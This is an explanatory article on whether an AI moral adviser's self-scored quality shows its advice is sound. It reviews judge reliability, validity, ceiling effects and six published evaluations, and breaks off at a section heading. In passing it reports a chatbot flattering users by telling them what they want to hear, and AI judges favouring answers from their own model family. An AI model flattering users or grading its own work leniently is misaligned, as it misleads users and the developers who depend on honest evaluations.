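# Can an AI Adviser Show That Its Moral Advice Is Sound by Scoring Itself?

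## What is being claimed when an AI adviser scores its own moral advice?

An AI moral adviser is a system that takes a description of somebody's dilemma and returns a recommendation, usually with reasons. It may be a single language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, or several models working together. One cheap way for developers to tell good advice from bad is to have a language model, which researchers call a judge, read the advice and score it. This is self-evaluation when the judge is the adviser's own model, a closely related model from the same developer, or a part of the same system.

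Many people now take personal questions to AI, though nobody has a reliable count of the moral ones. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of US adult citizens, 25% of those asked the question had used AI for advice on a personal matter. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a sample of a million conversations with the company's own chatbot and found that about 6% were requests for guidance on what the person should do. The company sorted these requests into nine topics, and ethics was not among the four largest. That ranking understates how many requests were moral, because a question about a marriage or a child is often a moral question too, and each conversation was counted only under its most prominent topic.

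Some users rely heavily on the answers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes people who ask a chatbot "am I doing the right thing" about their spending, dating or careers, sometimes over hundreds of exchanges, and then adopt its moral language.

### How the scoring works

Suppose a woman discovers that her brother has been paying his rent from their mother's bank account. Their mother has early dementia, and the brother provides nearly all her care. The woman asks an AI adviser whether to report him, confront him or let it go. It recommends, say, that she confront him privately and put the account under joint supervision.

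A program then pastes the dilemma and the answer into a prompt for the judge, along with a rubric, the written list of scoring criteria. The rubric might list moral soundness, attention to everyone affected, and clarity, with a sentence on what earns a 5 and what earns a 1. The judge returns a number from 1 to 5 for each criterion. The program repeats this for every dilemma and averages the numbers, and the developer reports the average as the quality of the advice. The dilemmas can come from almost anywhere. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tested 17 models on dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, a published collection of everyday quandaries, and from advice forums on Reddit.

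Self-scoring appeals to developers mostly because it saves time and money. Putting 200 dilemmas to two systems produces 400 answers. An ethicist who spent ten minutes on each would need about 67 hours, and would have to start again whenever the developer changed the system. A language model can score the same answers quickly and as often as needed.

There is also no known correct answer for the sister and her brother, as there is for a sum, so a program can't check the advice against one. Evaluators have mostly used human judgements as the standard instead. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models and found that 52 of them compared the models' judgements with some reference, such as the answers of crud-workers or experts. Nearly all the papers that graded the quality of moral reasoning relied on human assessors.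 An AI judge does this slow grading in their place.

To train newer models, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each of a set of made-up relationship problems, and a separate instance of Claude graded how well the responses followed the company's constitution, its written account of how Claude should behave. Automated graders, also Claude, found that the chatbot told people what they wanted to hear in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Staff checked a small subset of the grades by hand. A developer who publishes an average score for "moral soundness" is claiming much more than Anthropic did. Anthropic reported a reduction in one specific fault, and it lists what good AI guidance is among its open questions.

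### An invented example

The adviser and figures in this example are invented. A developer builds an advisory system in which several copies of one language model draft an answer, criticise it from different moral viewpoints and settle on a final version. The system answers 200 dilemmas. The same model, prompted as a judge, then rates each answer from 1 to 5 for "moral soundness". For comparison, the developer also has the judge score the model's answers to the same dilemmas without the advisory system.

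| | Fives | Fours | Threes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 150 | 40 | 10 | 4.70 |
| Plain model | 136 | 48 | 16 | 4.60 |

The adviser's 200 scores add up to 940 and the plain model's to 920. The developer announces that the adviser's advice is morally sound, with an average of 4.7 out of 5, and that the advisory system improves on the plain model. The arithmetic is correct, but "morally sound" could mean several things, and evidence that supports one meaning may be useless for another.

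### Four claims that a 4.70 might support

1. The advice meets the written rubric.
2. The advice is faithful to a named moral tradition, such as Kantian ethics or Catholic social teaching.
3. The advice matches the considered judgement of people, or of experts.
4. The advice is morally right.

These four claims run from weakest to strongest because each needs evidence from further from the adviser than the one before. The fourth can still be true when some of the others are false. For example, a blunt "report him" might be the right advice for the sister and still fail a rubric that rewards discussion of the alternatives.

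To support the first claim, a developer needs the rubric, the answers and somebody who can compare them carefully. If a criterion reads "names every person whose interests are at stake", a second reader can check whether the answer names the mother, the brother and the sister. Even this check can mislead, because scoring by criteria can reward a model for listing considerations that play no part in its reasoning, as Kierans, Dutt and colleagues point out in *Position*, an August 2026 paper on what evaluations of AI moral reasoning leave out. For example, an answer can mention the mother's dementia and then recommend something that ignores it.

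The invented developer has a further problem because the rubric's only criterion is "moral soundness". A score of five shows only that the judge called the answer sound, but the criterion's name makes the score look like direct evidence for the fourth and strongest claim.

People trained in a tradition can assess whether advice is faithful to its texts and principles. A scholar of Kant could say whether an answer labelled Kantian gives due weight to the prohibition on using the mother merely as a means. The 4.70 score is not evidence either way about such faithfulness, because the judge's prompt named no tradition.

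Faithfulness to the user's principles would not be enough to make advice good either. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) discuss proposals for advisers that apply whatever principles the user supplies, and repeat from that literature the example of a user whose principle is to maximise the suffering of others. An adviser could apply that principle flawlessly. Its designers would want to rule the principle out, but deciding which principles to rule out already requires a moral position.

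Supporting the third claim requires evidence from people, including who they were, how many took part, how long they thought about the case, and whether they heard the other side. They must also be asked whether the advice agrees with what they had worked out they should do. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026) reports that participants in a blind experiment preferred ChatGPT's ethical advice to that of a *New York Times* columnist 59.6% of the time, but this preference doesn't show that the advice matched conclusions they had reached themselves.

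### Reflecting values and applying norms

The second and third claims are easy to confuse. Kierans and colleagues explain the difference precisely by separating a "moral value problem" from a "moral norm problem".

The value problem is to predict P(*j* | *q*, π), the distribution of judgements *j* that a population π would give on a moral question *q*. If 60% of some group would tell the sister to confront her brother, 30% would tell her to report him and 10% would tell her to leave it alone (invented figures again), a model that predicts this split has solved the value problem for that question and that group.

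The norm problem starts with the same question and a normative theory *T*, such as utilitarianism. The task is to produce a judgement *j* and a justification *r* that validly derives *j* from the principles of *T* and the morally relevant features of the case. For the sister, a utilitarian *r* would have to derive the recommendation from an impartial weighing of the harm to the mother, the brother's need and the likely loss of a carer if he goes to prison or walks away.

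A model can match the population's answers without making a valid argument, or argue validly from *T* to a conclusion that most of the population rejects. The two abilities may well go together in practice, since a model learns both from human writing, but someone would have to show that.

Kierans and colleagues say that researchers often measure the first and report the second. Many evaluations use Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people care about, whose dimensions include care/harm and fairness/cheating. A high score on care shows that a model treats harm as important, but its advice could still vary widely depending on how it reasons about harm. A utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone affected. A Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means, whatever the total. A virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do.

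Their main example is the LLM Ethics Benchmark, from 2025. It defines moral reasoning as identifying dilemmas, weighing considerations and applying principles. That definition concerns norms, but the benchmark measures values, because it scores models by their patterns of response on the moral foundations.

The invented judge's scores blur the same distinction. The judge might give a five because an answer resembles what most people would say or because its reasoning holds up, and a reader couldn't tell which from the score. Solving both problems would still leave the fourth claim open, because the norm problem takes the theory *T* as given, and *T* may not be the right theory.

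### What "morally right" could mean

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral claim true, or whether anything does, and the disagreement affects what would count as evidence for the fourth claim.

A moral realist thinks there is a fact about what the sister ought to do that does not depend on what anybody believes. On this view, whole societies have been wrong about slavery, and a panel of experts or a language model could be wrong in the same way. The realist will treat the 4.70 as evidence only if there is some reason to think the judge's scores track the moral facts. Agreement with thoughtful people might be part of such a reason, but it could never be enough on its own.

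Constructivists hold that moral truths, such as the principles people would agree on under fair conditions, are products of the right kind of reasoning and don't have to match anything beyond it. To judge the adviser's answer, a constructivist would need to know who took part in the reasoning, whose objections counted, and whether anyone spoke for the mother. The score reveals little about this because it grades the finished answer. Constructivism may seem the view most favourable to self-evaluation, since the invented adviser does a lot of internal drafting and criticism, but several copies of one model arguing with each other are not obviously a fair hearing for the mother.

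A relativist holds that advice is right or wrong only relative to some framework, such as the standards of a culture. On this view, "Morally sound, 4.70" is incomplete in the way a speed is incomplete without a reference point. Once the developer names the framework, the fourth claim becomes similar to the second or third. The developer could name the model's own standards, which would make self-evaluation much better supported, but the score would not tell the sister what she wanted to know.

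Snoswell and colleagues try to avoid settling the matter. They argue that moral ground truth is unattainable outside extreme cases, because reasonable people disagree on most complex problems. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, they would ask whether an adviser is reasonable instead of whether it is correct. A realist can accept much of this, since a moral question may have a correct answer even if nobody can look it up.

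How much a developer has to establish also depends on what the adviser is for. Galatolo and colleagues describe a range of designs. If the adviser makes the moral judgement in the user's place, the developer has to establish the fourth claim. If it only applies the user's own principles, the developer mainly has to show that it applies them faithfully, though the difficulty about monstrous principles remains. Galatolo and colleagues favour a Socratic adviser, which helps users deliberate by laying out the relevant considerations and reasoning about them explicitly. Such an adviser does not have to be certain of the right answer. For this design, a single score for the soundness of the recommendation measures the wrong thing.

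### Reliability and validity

In testing theory, reliability is the extent to which repeated scoring, or scoring by different judges, gives the same result. A bathroom scale that shows the same weight three times in a row is reliable, even if that weight is three kilos off.

Researchers can measure reliability. Galatolo and colleagues had human annotators, all graduate students or above, assess short pieces of moral reasoning. In one task, they rated how convincingly a specific rule followed from an abstract value such as loyalty. In the other, they were given an argument that an action satisfied or broke the rule and marked it correct or incorrect. Their agreement on a standard measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 and 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators therefore agreed far more often than chance would predict but still disagreed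 a good deal, and alpha does not measure whether their judgments were correct.

Construct validity is how far a score reflects the quality it is supposed to measure. Suppose a school gives pupils who are still learning English a mathematics exam made up of long word problems in English. The marks may be perfectly repeatable, but they would also reflect how well the pupils read English, so a gifted mathematician could come near the bottom.

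Moral tests of language models have shown the same combination. Kierans and colleagues cite a 2024 study that gave models two questionnaires, one about abstract moral values and one about concrete violations. The models answered consistently within each questionnaire, but the values they endorsed in the first conflicted with their judgements in the second. Either questionnaire alone would have seemed to measure the models' morality consistently.

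Samuel Messick, an American psychologist whose work shaped the modern theory of testing, held that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test's scores. On this view, the invented judge can be valid only for a particular interpretation and use of its scores. The marks from the mathematics exam, for example, may serve quite well if the school wants to know which pupils can follow a mathematics lesson taught in English, but they will mislead a school that wants to know who has mathematical talent.

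The same applies to the 4.70. It might be decent evidence that the advice meets the rubric, if careful human readers using the same rubric arrive at similar scores. It would take much more evidence to show that the score has normative validity, meaning that it supports the conclusion that the advice is morally sound, rather than well written or well liked. Getting 4.70 again on a second run would be evidence only of reliability, because a judge that consistently favors its own model's answers would also repeat its scores.

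The comparison with the plain model also needs interpretation. The 20 extra points could mean that the advisory system's answers fit the rubric slightly better, or that the system makes the advice morally sounder. A developer could prove the first without having begun to prove the second.

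## How have published evaluations used AI judges to score moral advice?

Six evaluations from 2025 and 2026 used AI judges on moral questions in different ways. In five of them, the main results depend on a judge that scored answers from its own model or a closely related one. How much this weakens the results depends on safeguards such as a rubric or dilemmas from another source, or a check by people.

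### A judge that scored itself

In *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe*, Flynn (2026) tested 13 AI systems with questions from his own science-fiction novels. In one story, a robot child has an injured hand that her family is too poor to repair. In another, an engineer builds an army of robots that cannot feel hope. Flynn chose fiction because he thinks a system can recognise a textbook dilemma and produce the expected answer, and there is no expected answer to whether a robot without hope is suffering. The study did not involve people seeking advice about their own lives, but Flynn suggests that a low-scoring system may be unsuitable for open-ended moral advising.

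Flynn's rubric gives a system up to three points for each of four qualities: leaving a moral tension unresolved, engaging with the details of the story, reflecting on the limits of its self-knowledge, and reasoning inside a religious framework. According to his methods section, Claude judged all 13 systems, including itself, and was the only one to get full marks, 12 out of 12. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and an open model from OpenAI got 11, each losing a point on self-knowledge. Google's Gemini got 4. Flynn concludes that systems differ measurably in the depth of their moral reasoning.

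In his disclosure section, Flynn contradicts this account, writing that he did the scoring himself without Claude. Either Claude evaluated itself, or the scores came from the person who also wrote the novels, the questions and the rubric.

Flynn and a second rater, Rosemary Flynn, tested their own consistency. Each put the four Tess questions to ChatGPT in a separate session and scored the replies, and their totals were 11.5 and 12. Because they scored different replies, the comparison mixes differences between the raters with differences between ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT's total in the main results was 9, but that total also covers the robot army, so it doesn't prove that the AI judge was harsher than the two raters. Flynn reports no comparison of human and AI scores for the same replies.

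Flynn recused Claude from judging one further question, whether Tess's father is capable of salvation and damnation, because Claude was also a subject. The same reason for recusal applied to the main evaluation. Google's Gemini Pro and Microsoft's Copilot Pro replaced Claude as judges. Flynn calls them a conflict-free panel, but each also scored a system from its own company.

Flynn reports that the two judges put the six systems in exactly the same order while differing by 2 to 3 points on each, but the published scores don't show a perfect match. If two judges rank *k* systems at random, without ties, they agree perfectly with probability 1/*k*!, which is 1 in 6 for three systems and 1 in 720 for six. A perfect match on six systems would therefore be good evidence that the judges were not scoring at random.

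| System | Gemini Pro's score | Copilot Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 12 |
| Grok | 9 | 11 |
| Copilot | 9 | 9 |
| ChatGPT | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini | 6 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 | 6 |

Gemini Pro had a three-way tie for first place, so it did not rank Claude above Grok. Copilot Pro gave equal scores to Copilot and ChatGPT, which Gemini Pro separated by three points. Allowing for the ties, the rank correlation between the two judges is about 0.86, where 1 would be an identical order. If Gemini Pro had assigned its six scores to the systems at random, it would have matched Copilot Pro at least this well about once in 30 tries. The judges' scores also differ by 0 to 3 points. Much of that difference comes from the self-knowledge criterion, on which Gemini Pro gave every system zero because the question didn't ask the AI about itself, while Copilot Pro gave up to three.

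Even a perfect match would have been evidence only of reliability, since both judges may like answers that acknowledge a lot of uncertainty. Flynn acknowledges much of this. He describes the human comparison as pilot evidence, points out that Anthropic trains Claude to show the properties his scale rewards, and says someone independent must replicate the 12 out of 12 result before anyone treats it as settled.

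### Choosing a judge and checking it

An AI judge is easier to check when its task is narrow. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI advisers respond to a conversion from one religion to another in the same way as to the reverse. For example, one simulated user writes that they have been Catholic all their life but now feel drawn to Buddhism, and asks what the adviser thinks. Another describes moving from Buddhism to Catholicism. The study covered all 182 such pairings of 14 religions, and 20 advisers responded to each, giving 3,640 answers. The judge rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging), using a rubric that the team had refined through early experiments.

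To choose the judge, the researchers tried six models, all of which were also among the 20 advisers. They kept OpenAI's GPT 5.4 because its ratings were closest to the consensus of the others. This procedure selects the most typical AI judge, which will probably make any mistake the candidates share.

To check the AI judge, the team also had six people score 28 answers, four for each point on the scale. The raters' agreement with one another was 0.96, and GPT 5.4's agreement with their consensus was 0.90, on a measure where 1 is perfect. That is strong support for the judge on this task, though the 28 answers are fewer than 1% of the total. Spreading the answers evenly across the scale also makes a high correlation easier to reach than if most were near the middle.

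The human check found one exception: GPT 5.4 and the human raters differed by 0.8 points on average when scoring answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini often suggested combining the two faiths. People read that as encouragement because the user would be taking on new beliefs, while GPT 5.4 tended to read it as discouragement because the user would be keeping the old ones. However, the researchers also describe the gap the other way round, with GPT 5.4 finding Gemini's answers more encouraging than people did.

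For each religion, the researchers take the average rating *J* of answers about joining it and the average rating *L* of answers about leaving it. The main measure, an adviser's asymmetry, is the average of |*J* − *L*| over all the religions. If a judge has the common fault of rating every answer too high, say by half a point, the error cancels in the subtraction. It would not cancel if the judge were generous only toward answers that praised a particular religion.

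On average, the advisers favoured Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í faith and disfavoured atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. Grok 4.20 was the most lopsided. Israelsen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts, and they take no position on whether a chatbot should encourage conversion. A 7 on their scale is no better than a 1, so the scores describe the advice without rating its quality.

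*When AI Is Your Pastor* (Chao, 2026) uses AI judges to grade advice in a benchmark of 120 scenarios about Christian doctrine and pastoral care. The kinds of questions it addresses include one from a person whose spouse cites church teaching on submission as a reason to stay where they feel unsafe. Fourteen advisers answered under four sets of instructions, producing 8,792 scored answers. Three judges, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, scored up to five qualities of each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge was related to one of the advisers.

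Unlike a simple average, Chao's rubric caps an answer's total at 49 if it misses a risk of self-harm, however polished the rest is. Chao acknowledges that the rubric is Protestant in structure, though it includes adjustments for Catholic and Orthodox questions.

The advisers averaged 87.17 without special instructions and 91.13 with guidance about sources, safety and the limits of their authority. All 14 improved. The largest gain, from 85.9 to 96.7, was in referring people to a pastor, doctor or emergency service when they needed one. The guidance told the advisers to make such referrals and to be careful with sources, and both count toward the score, so the higher scores are mainly evidence that the advisers followed the guidance.

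Human reviewers had not yet checked the scores when Chao published in May 2026. As a stopgap, GPT-5.4, which was also one of the 14 advisers, played five reviewers, including a Southern Baptist, a Roman Catholic and an Eastern Orthodox Christian. In 1,680 comparisons, the judges gave higher scores than these simulated reviewers 92.3% of the time, by about 9 points on average.

The gap between the judges' scores and the simulated reviewers' scores also varied with the instructions. The judges scored answers 6.54 points higher than the simulated reviewers did when the advisers had no guidance, and 8.99 points higher when they had it. If the scenarios used for this check are typical, the guidance would have raised the simulated reviewers' scores by only about 1.5 points, compared with 3.96 for the judges' scores. A different set of instructions, which asked the advisers to compare Christian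 perspectives, scored 1.84 points higher than no instructions with the judges, but would score almost 4 points lower with the simulated reviewers.

Chao accepts that the size of the main improvement may be inflated but thinks its direction is probably right, because the judges were lenient under all the instructions. The arithmetic supports this conclusion for the guidance, but the reasoning fails for the comparison of perspectives, because leniency that varies this much can reverse a result. The simulated reviewers do not establish the true scores either, because one model played all five. Chao says they are no substitute for people and declines to claim that a high score predicts pastoral trustworthiness.

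### Giving the judge a tradition to apply

*FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) checks advice against texts from eight traditions, one of them secular philosophy. This approach can be used without a firm view about what makes advice good. Each of the 555 scenarios comes with written guidance that cites passages from the tradition's respected texts and tells the judge what faithful advice must do. Language models drafted this material under the researchers' direction. The judge scores advice from −1, if it goes against the user's tradition, to +1, if a wise companion in that tradition would endorse it.

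Five AI advisers answered each scenario, then responded after the user pushed once for the answer they wanted. In one scenario, a Catholic has to make medical decisions for a father who is dying of cancer in a place where assisted dying is legal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was told that the user was a practising Catholic. It first explained that the Church cannot approve of assisted dying and recommended palliative care and a call to a priest. The judge, Gemini 3.6 Flash, scored this answer +1. When the user asked Terra to set the faith aside, it replied that the father's own choice carries great weight in secular medical ethics, and the score fell to −1.

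Many secular ethicists would defend the second reply. The −1 is still a reasonable score for faithfulness to Catholic teaching, which is what FaithfulBench measures. It is not a finding about whether the father may choose to die, and Kadous and colleagues don't present it as one.

When users did not mention their faith, the advisers averaged +0.45 on Buddhism, Taoism and secular philosophy and −0.03 on Roman Catholicism and Sunni Islam. After the advisers read a one-page guide to the user's tradition, these averages rose to +0.85 and +0.71. Kadous and colleagues conclude that the advisers can mostly give faithful advice but often fail to notice that the user needs it. The judges also read the guide before scoring, so some of the gain may come from advisers repeating its language.

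Two judges, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored nearly every answer. The advisers included Gemini itself and Claude Sonnet 5, which is related to Opus. The judges' scores correlated at 0.83. When users had not mentioned their faith, Gemini gave its own answers an average of +0.119, while Opus gave the same answers +0.087. Kadous and colleagues say that Gemini slightly favoured its own answers and that this does not affect its place in the ranking.

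Their other figures make the cause less clear. Gemini also scored Inkling, an adviser from the unrelated company Thinking Machines, 0.04 higher than Opus did. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only adviser that Opus scored higher than Gemini did, by 0.002. Gemini's scores put Inkling and Sonnet nearly level, while Opus's lower score for Inkling gave Sonnet a small lead. These differences are tiny and may not reflect bias, but it is hard to determine their cause using two judges that each come from the same company as one of the advisers.

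Experts checked the standard for three of the eight traditions: Sunni Islam, Judaism and Roman Catholicism. Each reviewer read the guide, a sample of ten scenarios and some of the judges' verdicts. The review of the Jewish material led to corrections in the guide and in four scenarios, but these barely changed the average scores. Kadous and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers were all members of the team, that no human raters scored the full set of answers, and that two AI judges are not ground truth.

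### Limiting what the judge decides

Researchers can also keep AI judges out of the main result. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models how acceptable people in a given country find things like divorce, bribery and drinking alcohol. Each model recalled the local norms, reasoned briefly and gave a number from −1 to +1. The researchers correlated these numbers with national averages from the World Values Survey and a Pew Research Center survey. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, had a correlation of 0.90 with the World Values Survey. This calculation uses no AI judge, so a judge's bias toward models from its own family can't affect it.

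Each of the 20 models also acted as a judge, marking the other 19 models' reasoning as valid or invalid. Mohammadi and colleagues compared these verdicts with how well each model predicted people's survey answers. Models whose reasoning was approved more often tended to predict the World Values Survey better, with a correlation of 0.74. On the Pew survey the correlation was 0.39, which is too weak to rule out chance with only 20 models. There were also clear exceptions. For example, the judges approved Llama-3.2-3B's reasoning 84% of the time and Phi-3's 75% of the time, although Phi-3 matched the World Values Survey considerably better.

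Comparison with the surveys also showed that the models predicted opinion much better in Western regions (average correlation 0.82) than in non-Western ones (0.61). Judges with the same gap in their knowledge could easily have missed this. But predicting what a population thinks is only the value problem described earlier, and a survey answer is not necessarily a considered judgement. Mohammadi and colleagues also warn that national averages hide disagreement within countries.

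*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to score advice, but people supplied the cases and checked the judge. The benchmark has 400 messages from fictional users whose circumstances restrict them in ways they don't mention. One user is a PhD student in the United States who can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban. The researchers wrote the messages by hand, basing them on reports by United Nations agencies and human rights groups. Messages they tried generating with models stated the restriction outright, hid it too well or sounded like an outsider's description.

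Current and recent residents of the relevant regions then tested a random sample of 200 messages by reading each one without any background and saying who they thought was writing. They recognised the situation in 94.5% of cases, so when an adviser misses it, the message usually did contain enough clues.

The judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was also one of the 15 advisers. It scored five things from 1 to 5: understanding of the situation, whether the user could do what the adviser recommended, tone, honesty about uncertainty, and safety from physical and social harm. Before scoring, it had to list the restrictions it could find and quote the words that revealed them. When scoring harm, it also used the facts that the message left out. On a subset of answers, its agreement with annotators from the regions was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1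 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.5, another adviser, also agreed closely with Gemini on a subset.

Every adviser scored higher for understanding the user's situation than for recommending things the user could do, by 0.81 points on average. The best adviser, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 4.76 for tone but only 3.08 for safety. A developer who reported only an overall quality score would have hidden that difference.

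Most of what this judge scores is factual, and somebody local can confirm it. Under the kafala system, for instance, a migrant worker's legal status depends on her employer, so she may not be able to follow advice to "find another job". Moral advice often fails on facts like this, and human checks can show that a judge is catching the failures. Agreement about the facts doesn't settle whether the worker ought to take the risk of leaving.

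### The six evaluations compared

The last column of the table uses the four claims from the invented example: that advice meets the rubric (1), is faithful to a named tradition (2), matches people's considered judgement (3), or is morally right (4). The researchers who ran the six evaluations collected no evidence that could establish claim 4, and none of them claims to have established it.

| Evaluation | Judge | Rubric | Cases | Claim the evidence could reach |
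|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flynn | Claude, also a subject, by one of two accounts; two replacements in the sub-study, each scoring a system from its own company | Flynn's own | From Flynn's own novels | 1, if somebody independent repeats the scoring |
| Israelsen and colleagues | GPT 5.4, also an adviser; six people checked 28 answers | The team's own | One question template for every pairing of 14 religions | 1, for a rubric about encouragement, not soundness |
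| Chao | Three relatives of advisers; only another AI had checked them | Chao's own, Protestant in structure | Purpose-written scenarios, not real users' questions | 1; also 2, if human reviewers confirm the scores |
| Kadous and colleagues | One adviser and one relative of an adviser | AI drafts from respected texts; team experts audited three of eight traditions | AI drafts under the team's direction, with the same audit | 2, most firmly for the three audited traditions |
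| Mohammadi and colleagues | None in the main measure | None; national survey averages serve as the standard | Topics from two international surveys | Part of 3: public opinion, which may not be considered judgement |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash, also an adviser; people from the regions checked a subset | The team's own | Handwritten from human rights reports; local people checked half | 1, and part of 3: whether the user could follow the advice |

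## What does an average near the top of the scale show?

In the invented example, the judge gave fives to 150 of the adviser's 200 answers and to 136 of the plain model's. Five is the highest score, so the judge can't mark any of these answers as better than the others. Statisticians call this loss of information a ceiling effect, and it occurs when most scores are at or near the top of the scale.

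Ratings from 1 to 5 form a Likert-type scale, a short series of ordered options. Each option covers a range of quality, and the top one covers everything above a certain point. Suppose two answers give the sister the same advice, but only one works out who would care for her mother if her brother walked away. If the less thorough answer earns a five, the more thorough one can't score higher, so the ratings don't show the difference between them.

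### How the cap shrinks a difference

Imagine a judge that measures quality perfectly but has to write down 5 for anything above 5. Let the quality of a system's answers follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a true mean μ and a standard deviation of 1. The average recorded score is then 5 − *s*, where *s* is the average shortfall below 5, counting answers above 5 as zero. With *d* = μ − 5,

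*s* = φ(*d*) − *d*(1 − Φ(*d*))

Here φ(*d*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *d*, and Φ(*d*) is the area under it to the left of *d*.

For a system with a true mean of 5.5, *d* is 0.5, φ(*d*) is 0.352 and 1 − Φ(*d*) is 0.309. The shortfall is 0.352 − 0.5 × 0.309 = 0.198, so the recorded average is about 4.80. For a system with a true mean of 6.5, the shortfall is 0.029 and the recorded average is about 4.97. The true means differ by 1.0, or one standard deviation, but the recorded averages differ by only about 0.17.

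| True mean | Recorded mean | Recorded standard deviation | Answers scored 5 | Correlation of score with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 4.30 | 0.74 | 31% | 0.93 |
| 5.5 | 4.80 | 0.41 | 69% | 0.75 |
| 6.5 | 4.97 | 0.15 | 93% | 0.45 |

The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, falls from 1 to 0.17 for the middle system and to 0.02 for the best one. This loss of variation also weakens correlations. The imaginary judge makes no mistakes below the cap, but its scores for the best system have a correlation of only 0.45 with true quality. A researcher who compared those scores with an uncapped standard might wrongly blame the judge for a weak correlation caused by the cap.

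### Near-perfect agreement and a low kappa

Measures of agreement also give odd results near the top of the scale. Suppose two judges each decide whether 200 answers deserve a five. Both say yes to 188 and no to 2. They disagree about the other 10, where each judge alone says yes to five. They agree on 95% of the answers.

Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected measure that Iranmanesh and colleagues used for their judge, has this formula:

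κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

*A* is the observed agreement, 0.95. *C* is the agreement expected if each judge assigned its yeses at random. Each judge says yes to 193 answers, or 96.5%, so *C* is 0.965² + 0.035² = 0.9325, and κ is only about 0.26. If each judge had said yes to half the answers, the same 95% agreement would have given a κ of 0.90.

Both figures are correct. The judges almost always agree because they give almost every answer a five, but they agreed on only two of the 12 answers that at least one of them marked down. The low kappa doesn't prove that the judges are careless, because the sample contained few weak answers to test them on.

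The intraclass correlation (ICC) similarly measures how closely raters' scores match relative to how much the rated items differ, with 1 being perfect agreement. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human ratings on several kinds of task. The average AI and human scores were 8.5% of the scale apart on open-ended questions and 10.2% apart on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. But the ICC was 0.517 for the open-ended questions and 0.905 for the sentences, so scores can be close together and still be a poor guide to which answer is better.

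### The gap of 0.10

To estimate the true difference between the systems averaging 4.70 and 4.60, the invented developer could assume that quality follows a bell curve with the same spread for both. If 75% of the adviser's answers score a five, its mean quality is 0.67 standard deviations above the threshold for a five. The plain model, with 68%, has a mean 0.47 above it. On that assumption, the true gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, or about a quarter if the developer uses the threshold for a four instead.

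The scores can't confirm the assumption, because they don't measure how good the fives are. If the scale went above five, and the plain model's fives averaged 5.2 on it while the adviser's averaged only 5.0, the plain model's total would rise from 920 to about 947, above the adviser's 940.

The gap could also be due to chance. If the two sets of scores were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.02 to 0.22. But both systems answered the same dilemmas, so the scores are probably not independent, and the developer should compare the answers dilemma by dilemma. Both systems got a five on at least 86 of the 200 dilemmas, and perhaps as many as 136, so those dilemmas provide no evidence that either system is better.

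### Good advice, easy cases or a lenient judge

A high average can come from uniformly good advice, from cases too easy to expose weaknesses, or from a judge that is lenient or uses only the top of the scale. A simple model shows why nobody can separate these causes by looking at the scores:

score = the smaller of 5 and (*q* + *e* + *l*)

where *q* is the quality of the adviser's answer on a case of ordinary difficulty, *e* is how much easier than ordinary the case is, and *l* is the judge's leniency. An adviser with an average *q* of 5.5, ordinary cases and a fair judge would average 4.80. So would one with an average *q* of 4.5 and cases one point easier, or a judge one point more lenient. The whole distribution of scores would be the same, so no statistic calculated from it could help.

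An average near the top may well be the result of good advice. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that models have substantial moral knowledge and that even some smaller ones reason well under better testing conditions. An adviser that gives sound advice on everyday dilemmas should score near the top, and it would be a mistake to mark it down just to spread out the scores.

To find out why an average is high, a developer has to change one part of the evaluation and hold the rest fixed. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) kept the judges and changed what they rated. Their scores had bunched near the top on reference translations and summaries, which normally serve as model answers. When they rated the output of real systems, every judge's average fell and its scores spread out. The judges could already tell good work from bad, and their scores had bunched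 because few of the references were bad.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) did the reverse, giving different judges the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems. Two open models from OpenAI used most of the scale from 1 to 10, while two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored nearly every solution close to 10, so the uniformly high scores came from the judges.

But AI judges are not always lenient. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 AI judges of student essays, only one scored the essays above the human standard, by 30 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The harshest scored them 189 points below it. On average the judges overrated the weakest fifth of the essays and underrated the strongest, which moved scores toward the middle. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), on clinical scoring, cites several other studies that found AI judges avoiding extreme ratings. So a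 developer can't correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed amount, and has to measure it for each judge and task.

### A counselling study with experts and AI judges

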